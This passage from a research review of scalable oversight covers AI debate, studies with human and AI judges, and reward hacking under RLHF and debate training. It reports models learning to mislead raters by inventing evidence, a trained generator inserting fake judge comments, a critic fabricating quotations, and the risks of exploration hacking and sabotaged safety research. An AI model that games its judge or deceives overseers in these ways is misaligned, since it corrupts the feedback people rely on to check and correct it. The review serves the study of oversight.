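Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem by having the laboratory digitally sign each result. The company can then prove that it holds genuine results for a suitable molecule without showing the molecule or the results. The partner can check the proof with little work and without an honest debater's help. But she has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results and keep its signing key safe, and the laboratory still sees the molecule. A doctor could similarly sign her judgements about an employee's medical records, so that an employer could confirm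 he was fit to work at heights without reading the records.

### What a safety case based on debate would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does safety research inside an AI company. The main worry is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company would use debate to train the system to be honest, and would continue the training while the system is in use.

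The argument holds only if the system has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and its work can tolerate some errors.

To become good at debating, the system has to try a wide enough range of arguments during training. A system that deliberately avoided some of them could keep training from changing its behaviour, a problem known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore need some guarantee against it, which depends more on how the system is trained than on the rules of debate.

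The theory of debate mostly addresses whether good debaters would be honest. Flawed arguments that nobody can refute must not win, so the research claims would need stable arguments behind them. The judges' mistakes must also be few enough, or hard enough to exploit, that debaters don't gain by lying. None of the theorems proves this for human judges. The institute's proposal on human error identifies systematic mistakes as a weak point of this safety case.

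The last requirement limits where anyone could use the argument. The team's post about the sketch says it covers a system that is used only inside the company and is not extremely superhuman. The team thinks this use can tolerate a few mistakes if the surrounding software is secure, since further training can correct a system that occasionally reports a false result. A regulator who approves a faulty reactor valve may not be able to correct the mistake in time.

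## Do human judges reach the truth more often after a debate?

The theorems about debate assume that the judge makes no mistakes in her small part of the work. People do make mistakes, so only experiments can show whether debate brings them closer to the truth.

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University (NYU) asked human judges hard questions about short stories they only had time to skim. Reading arguments for two competing answers, in debates of one or two turns, did not make the judges more accurate. The debates may have been too short. The judges had also seen the stories, so the debaters knew little that the judges couldn't find themselves.

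### Stories the judge can't read

Julian Michael and others from the same group got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by hiding the story from the judges completely. Researchers call this information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters have a text the judge cannot read in full. Two people who had read the story argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short quotations. Other judges took part in a consultancy, in which they questioned one person who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

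Judges in a consultancy knew which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was true. Consultants defending a false answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so they must have believed consultants defending a true answer about 88% of the time.

This evidence is fairly thin. The difference between 84% and 74% was only just significant (p = 0.04), and there was no significant difference when AI models did the arguing. A single debate between humans took people around two hours, so large samples are hard to collect. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of wrong verdicts in the human debates to errors by the honest debater, and 52% of those in consultancies to a consultant hiding the relevant evidence. More skilful arguers should make fewer errors when honest and hide evidence better, so as skill increases, judges should become more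 accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best.

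These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the stories score about 89% on hard questions from the same collection. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so the ceiling for the judges is probably higher than 89%.

To vary the debaters' skill, the researchers had a model write up to 16 drafts of each argument and used another model to choose the most persuasive. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when the consultants were more persuasive, as Michael's team had expected. On these questions, debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the right answer.

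### Why a hidden story is not like missing expertise

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks only the facts in it, and could answer the question herself if she were allowed to read it. If one debater says that the captain died in the crash, the other can quote a later page on which the captain orders dinner, and the judge understands at once that he survived.

Hidden-story experiments test whether an opponent will bring out evidence that a liar leaves out. This is useful because omissions are so hard for a non-expert to notice. But the experiments don't test whether judges can weigh the evidence once they have it, which a layperson judging a dispute in toxicology would need to do. A toxicologist could quote a genuine sentence from a paper, and the layperson might not know whether the dose was relevant, whether the animals were a good model for humans, or whether the conclusion followed. Non-experts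 who attempted the graduate-level GPQA questions scored only 34%, even with access to the web.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a future model could be stronger than its supervisor in ways other than access to information. Debate has had less impressive results when no text is hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges in that situation did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question directly.

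### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at NYU then tried to create a real gap in expertise. They recruited five judges who could not program but had worked on Khan's debates, showed them a short piece of code, and asked which of two outputs it would produce from a given input. In some sessions two AI models argued for different outputs, and in others a single model argued for one of them. The judges could also use a search engine, but on average they visited fewer than one website per session.

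The researchers abandoned the project after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo argued so badly for wrong outputs that it rarely fooled anyone. They switched to harder questions and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying. They removed those hints and gave the model arguing for the wrong answer a doctored record of the program running, to help it argue in detail. It still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder questions the model defending the right answer did too.

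The project's author concluded that the setting was invalid, rather than that debate had failed, because judges did so well with a single consultant. The experiment was supposed to simulate an AI system able to exploit people's ignorance, but these models were too poor at deceiving judges for debate to add anything.

That seems right, but the same reasoning could be abused. A researcher who throws out every setting in which consultancy works well will be left with those where debate has the most room to look better. The NYU team had at least planned from the start to use consultancy to check whether the setting was valid. Their pilots were also far too small to show much either way. It was still unclear whether laypeople can judge a debate about something they couldn't follow on their own.

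### Claims people already have opinions about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 instead of fiction. One of the 121 claims was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge gave a verdict, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds and gave a second verdict. The models could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges could not open.

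| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate, compared with consultancy, helped people with mainstream views most, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics. The gains differ because consultancy made people with mainstream views much less accurate but made sceptics more accurate. Compared with their own first verdicts, both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate therefore seems to have helped the two groups equally, which is arguably a better result for it than the one the researchers emphasise.

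The comparison has a problem, however, because all the judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and had more practice. Their first verdicts were only two points better, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy depends on this comparison, but the seven-point gain from debate does not.

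Judges were also less overconfident after debates than after consultancies. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the correct answer, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and did worse after consultancies.

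The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to 4 for climate change.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest of these studies by number of participants (507). They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and controlled nuclear fusion. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had only the model's general knowledge to draw on, whereas those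 in the story-reading experiments had a hidden text.

Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, for instance whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements about it, read a debate and chose again, without being allowed to look anything up. In the main debate condition, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). In the consultancy condition, the accuracy of the 80 participants went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

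The starting score of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, partly because of the study's design. The researchers wanted to test whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs as well as disturb correct ones, so they made sure that about half the participants began with the wrong general belief. Those participants tended to choose the specific statement that fitted their belief, and only 20% of them initially chose the correct statement.

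The gain depends on what judges believed beforehand. Those who started with the wrong general belief improved by 24 points but were still right only 44% of the time. Those who started with the right one improved by 8.5 points, so a group made up mostly of such judges would probably gain less than 16 points.

A group that starts below 50% could also improve just because some people guess again. The number of people who changed their minds shows that this doesn't fully explain the improvement.

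| | Wrong at first | Of these, switched to right | Right at first | Of these, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right, so the arguments were moving people towards the truth. After consultancy, the two groups switched about equally often, as they would have if they had been guessing again.

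The 16-point gain is probably still too high, because two other groups did the same thing up to this point and gained less. These 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. The 127 who would then discuss it with other people gained 11 points, and the 105 who would discuss it with two AI models gained 4. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain of about ten points is a better estimate, and with this many people it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

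### Is 58% enough to act on?

After a debate, the 92 people in the main condition judged correctly 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error runs from about 47% to 68%, so their verdicts were not clearly better than chance and would not be reliable enough for a regulator to approve a reactor valve.

| | What the debaters had that judges lacked | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
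|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A hidden story | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | A hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Web sources on COVID-19 | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Wider knowledge of science | 41% | 49% | 58% |

Judges did best when software confirmed the quotations and worst when they had to rely entirely on what the debaters told them. In one of Carro's debates, one side said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other said that nobody had managed reliable commercial supersonic flight. A quick web search would have settled this. Debate may need some evidence that judges can check for themselves, as it does in theory. But the studies differ in many other ways. For example, Khan's judges had been trained and selected, whereas each of Carro's participants saw only one debate.

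Some of the judges' answers may also have been counted as errors because the answer key was wrong. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialists checked them. For supersonic flight, the statement marked true was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The one marked false was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The US government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971, and the ban came three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, so a judge who knew this history might reasonably hesitate between the two statements.

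Confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy here than in the COVID-19 study. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers that people were at least 85% sure of, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but just over a quarter of the answers remained. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to any available specialists.

### Does one debate teach people about the next question?

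Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who learns from a debate about US policy that Concorde really flew should be able to work out that the crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight, not a test. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to carry over to related questions.

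The evidence doesn't show that the benefit of a debate carries over to a related question that wasn't debated. People answered the related question correctly 58.4% of the time, but a test of whether this was better than chance gave a corrected p-value of 1.0, so guessing could easily have produced the result. (The correction multiplies p-values and caps them at 1, so this doesn't prove that there was no effect.) The argument for carry-over is that these people scored almost the same as others did on the debated question. But the groups were so small that true accuracy on the related question could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than on the debated one. The benefit may still carry over, which would be valuable because nobody can hold a debate about every question, but a larger experiment would be needed to show it.

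### Voting helps, but discussion doesn't

Carro and colleagues also combined answers that participants had given alone into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate but never discussed it together. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and the latter was the highest human accuracy in the study. The gain after the debate was statistically significant with both ways of counting votes.

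Ordinary arithmetic explains most of the benefit of voting. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 58.6%, the average for people who had read a debate, this comes to 62.8%, almost exactly the observed result. Weighting votes by confidence may well be better than a simple majority, since confident people were right more often, but it raised the number of correct groups only from 45 to 47 (65.3%), too small an increase to show that it is.

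Discussing the debate with each other made almost no difference to judges' accuracy. In the condition where they talked for three to ten minutes, they were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, though their confidence rose by five points. An organisation that wants several judges should probably collect their verdicts before they meet.

### AI models as judges

If people are such weak judges, a company might prefer to use a smaller AI model, which would also be much cheaper. Khan's AI judges scored 76% with debates about stories hidden from them and 48% without debates, but they could not have had the answers beforehand. Carro's AI judges had probably been trained on most of the facts being debated, and their results were inconsistent.

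| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the large loss by Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small models. Without instructions about what to believe, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the true side opened the debate and 42% when the false side did. Anyone using a small model as a judge should at least run each debate in both orders.

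To imitate the human groups, the researchers also instructed models to take on either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when assigned the right belief and slightly less accurate when assigned the wrong one, though neither change was significant. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if given good reasons. These instructions conflict, so a model that kept the wrong belief may only have been following the first one.

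When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged as a panel, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to give way as one in the majority, whoever was right. Making the panel reach a consensus reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in more varied panels, which had seven judges drawn from five models, each with a different persona.

The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker AI models, which don't. This fairly describes the changes, but the models had far fewer errors to correct. Even Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were after reading a debate. Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gap on COVID-19 claims, where GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8% after debates and the human judges scored 70.1%. GPT-4o scored 78.5% when they gave it personas modelled on the human participants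 and let the debaters see those personas.

### Would it be better just to ask the AI?

In all these consultancies, the adviser was wrong half the time because the researchers assigned its answers. This makes the comparison with debate fair, since one side of a debate is always wrong, but most AI systems that people use don't work this way. An adviser that chooses its own answer may be right far more often, and consultancy then looks much better.

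The COVID-19 study allows a rough calculation. Its judges ended up with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was defending it, and 37% of the time when the consultant was defending the wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability q, and people react to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

When the adviser is right half the time (q = 50%), this gives the 60% in the study. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, it gives 79%, nine points more than people achieved with debate. The two methods are equal when q is about 70%. Above that level, people who accepted every answer would also beat the debate judges.

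Carro's participants would have gained even more by asking a model for the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 93% of the same kind of questions correctly without any debate. When the questions are everyday ones and the model is reasonably honest, reading a debate and deciding for yourself seems a poor use of time.

Debate makes more sense if the AI might be lying. A system could be right on 95% of questions and deceptive on the few that bear on its goals, such as whether its own code contains a back door. A person who trusted it on those questions would be wrong nearly every time. In a debate, someone always argues for the truth, so the judge's accuracy doesn't fall in the same way, provided the honest debater argues as well as the liar.

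No experiment with human judges has yet tested debate against a liar trained to win by targeting whatever a particular judge is most likely to get wrong. Carro's debaters defended statements that the researchers had given them, so they couldn't steer the argument towards a judge's likely mistakes. Khan's debaters came closest to adapting to their audience, by submitting the most persuasive of 16 drafts, but none of the AI debaters had been trained with rewards for winning.

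## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge weaker than itself?

Developers already train chatbots to win people's approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the chatbot can earn high scores for wrong answers.

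Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, the rater accepts 70% of its answers. The model can raise that to 80% by being right 80% of the time. It can also stay right 60% of the time and make its wrong answers so convincing that the rater accepts 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. It affects non-expert overseers even if they never rate anything, because the model they consult learned from raters like them.

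### People's error rates before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the programming model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because the human evaluators also relied on simple tests.

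The evaluators then checked answers from before and after the training. The 35 people who checked the story answers had the text but only three minutes. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
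| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator thought of but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version written before training.

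These figures probably overstate how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories short (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain the answer. The reward models received none of the story text. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason first, training this time raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

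They did not repeat the part with human participants, so nobody knows how the corrected training would affect people's error rates. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off a smaller share of the problems, roughly 30%. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design. That is a fair defence of limiting what the reward models saw, since a judge who can't see the story is in much the same position as a rater who knows no astrophysics. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained is harder to justify, because a capable AI system usually knows far more about the subject than its rater.

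### Training for solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is right. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier with right solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

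In each training round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones by studying a mixture of earlier solutions, with the correct answers supplied. The prover then trains against the improved verifier. In its helpful role, the prover always earns more for a right solution than for a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Ordinary training on approval lacks this rule because it has no answer key.

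A model trained only to get the right answer became accurate, but people in a hurry found its solutions hard to check. The helpful prover's solutions stayed easy to check but were somewhat less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no human took part in the training.

They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones. So the same process produced one model that is easier to oversee and another that is better at hiding its mistakes, and an overseer would need to know which one she was using.

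### Why use a weaker AI as the judge?

A training run needs a verdict on every attempt the model makes, sometimes millions in total, and people are too slow and expensive to provide them. Researchers therefore often use a weaker AI model in place of the non-expert. They can choose how weak it is and measure its mistakes on questions with known answers. Companies may also come to use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make the weaker AI the actual judge rather than a substitute for a person.

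But an AI judge shares much of its training data and design with the model it judges, so it may follow arguments that a layperson couldn't. It also has weaknesses that people may not share. In the study by Carro and colleagues, for example, small AI judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the arguments changed. Kirchner's result is some evidence that what is clear to a small model is also clear to people, but it comes from school mathematics, which most adults can follow.

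*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with other methods on nine tasks, using AI judges and about five million model calls. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. When the judge couldn't see the relevant text, debate also led to more accurate verdicts than letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. That advantage largely disappeared when nothing was hidden from the judge.

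The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the AI when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Since the AI was usually right, total accuracy did not improve. But catching wrong answers may matter more for training, because rewarding a model for a mistake teaches it to repeat the mistake.

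### When does a critic help a weak judge?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. In their debates, a strong model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is right. They found that for debate to help, the critic has to know something the judge doesn't, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

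In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, it made no detectable difference. With a critic, the judge also did less checking of its own and tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it.

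A judge didn't need to know how to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but its score rose by 14 points with a critic's help. A critic can point to a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule, and a much weaker judge can check that square. This is encouraging for an overseer whose experts can point to something she can check.

Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an organisation could run the same test on its own critic and judge before relying on them.

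### Should the experts cooperate instead?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that weak judges do badly at choosing between two sophisticated arguments. The researchers asked two AI advisers who disagreed to look for the crux, the point their disagreement depended on. After each turn, an adviser could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The advisers had up to five turns to agree before a weaker model gave the verdict.

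The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Advisers try to agree | 62.1% |
| Always follow the more accurate adviser | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate by 13 points, but debate did no better here than picking one of the two advisers' answers at random. The judge contributed almost nothing to cooperation's better result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy therefore depends on the adviser who is wrong giving way, but often the one who was right did so instead. On the hardest questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, judges scored about 38% after the discussion and 57% when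 they read the two arguments separately.

Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". They assume that the advisers are generally honest, and concede that a dishonest one would be a problem. This seems too generous to cooperation, because a debate would still give a dishonest adviser an opponent. Cooperation may well be better than debate when the advisers are honest, but an overseer who accepts 99.7% of what they agree on is not checking it. Cooperation's advantage over debate also disappeared with a stronger judge, who could get more out of a debate.

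### Training a model to debate

These comparisons don't show how debate changes a model over time, because the models weren't rewarded for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is like RLHF but with an AI model as the judge.

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays two roles. As the generator, called Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, called Bob, it reads the solution and says what is wrong with it. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never update. After reading the problem, solution and critique, it votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Alice gains by writing solutions that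 the judge still accepts after reading the critique, and Bob gains by finding errors that the judge will recognise.

In the single-player baseline, Alice plays without Bob, and her reward is the share of votes she wins. A third version rewards Alice for matching the answer key, which gives an approximate ceiling. The other two versions use the key only to measure results, not in training.

Without a critic, the judge's approval of Alice's solutions kept rising while her accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. She began inserting comments made to look as if they came from the judge or from Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, this behaviour did not become common. The judge remained about as good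 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peak itself was slightly higher with debate, at 74.74% against 72.63% for the baseline. Training with the answer key reached 77.30%. Researchers often express such a result as the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling that a method covers:

(debate − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%.

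Out of 1,000 new problems, debate would thus get about 21 more right than the baseline, and the answer key about 47 more. The percentage makes the gain sound larger than it is because the whole gap is small. It is also imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were really 75.85%, the low end of its margin of error, the same gain would be 66% of the gap.

The steadiness is the more useful result. The baseline peaked at 72.63%, but the researchers could identify that peak only because they had the answers. A developer without them would see the judge's approval rising and would probably train for too long. Even the baseline shows that a weak judge can be useful up to a point, since the judge solved only 66.7% of the problems itself.

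Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether the rewards would overcome the instruction. The rewards did overcome it, with or without a critic, and Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as usual. But an instruction is easy to unlearn, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive during earlier training.

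### The critic can fool the judge too

The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge, so it has the same incentive to cheat as the generator. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer ones. Kenton and colleagues then limited the critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, training with debate will probably end in judge hacking.

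The limit worked, but it also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Telling Bob to be honest did not help. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and his critiques mixed real gaps in the reasoning with quibbles about the wording of the problem.

Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its responses to 50 words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge recover and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Elasky's team found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win, so a reply may be most useful when the critic bluffs.

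Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making Alice number her steps and keep each one short should have made checking easier, but it lowered her peak accuracy and led to a sharper decline afterwards.

Even when the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob, the critic, for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones himself. They suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to sway. An expert trying to convince a layperson may have the same difficulty.

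### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

In October 2026, Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*) tested whether a judge fails sooner the further it falls behind the model it judges. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics with eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw no answer key and replied only yes or no. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, under three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, on problems it had not trained on.

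| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted, start → end | Answers that were right, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations. Rewarding the larger model for matching the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to have held that model back. The smaller model did not clearly improve even when rewarded this way.

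The wrong answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but gave their total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Anyone could catch that error by redoing the sum, but in a specialist field a non-expert may not know which step to redo.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end. A judge's size relative to the model in training was a poorer guide. A judge six times the size of its model was fooled after about 26 steps, while another that was only five times the size of its model, but better at recognising right answers, was fooled after about 90. Two 7-billion-parameter judges also differed widely by the later stages of training, when the one from the Qwen family accepted 47% of the smaller model's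 wrong answers and the one from the OLMo family accepted 89%.

Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas an overseer would be weaker than its model. The one smaller judge could solve the problems about as well as its model. The results are still a reason to measure how well a particular judge recognises errors before training begins, rather than rely on its size or reputation.

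### Claims without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can check a model's answers, so they can detect reward hacking if, for example, the judge's approval rate rises from 70% to 80% while accuracy stays at 60%. Nobody has an accuracy figure for forecasts of a chemical's long-term effects, so researchers couldn't tell whether rising approval meant the model was getting better at toxicology or only at sounding like a toxicologist.

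Some of these methods need an answer key. Kirchner's game uses one to decide which solutions to reward, so developers would have to train on questions with known answers and hope the clear style carried over to questions without them. Debate training needs only a judge, so developers could apply it to research proposals or safety assessments. No one knows whether it would work there. A weak judge may decide based on style when there is no single false step for a critic to point to.

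In one of Kenton's side experiments, the team trained models on a fifth of the usual problems. Models rewarded for right answers then did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones. The difference was smaller for models rewarded by the judge, apparently because a trick that fools a judge on one problem tends to fool it on others, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A model might therefore learn such tricks on a few badly judged questions and use them widely, perhaps even in other fields, though the team did not test that.

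The experiments also graded only final answers, so a model that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. A regulator assessing a reactor valve needs the reasons as well. Peer prediction doesn't need an answer key, but it wouldn't reveal a reason that all the models had left out.

A developer could keep a set of specialist questions that experts have already settled out of training, and compare the model's accuracy on them with the judge's approval as training continues. This is close to sandwiching, and it would reveal the kind of divergence that Kenton and Wang measured, at least on questions like those in the test. Informal spot checks are a poor substitute because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to convince its human raters may also convince the developers who check its progress.

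## How do graph-based tools break a technical claim into parts?

Fluent writing can persuade a judge who can't check a report's content. Graph-based tools replace the prose with short statements joined by labelled links, which a person or a program can check one at a time. A regulator with a 40-page safety report could then ask which statements have supporting evidence and which ones the conclusion depends on, instead of asking whether the whole report is right.

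### One objection, two drawings

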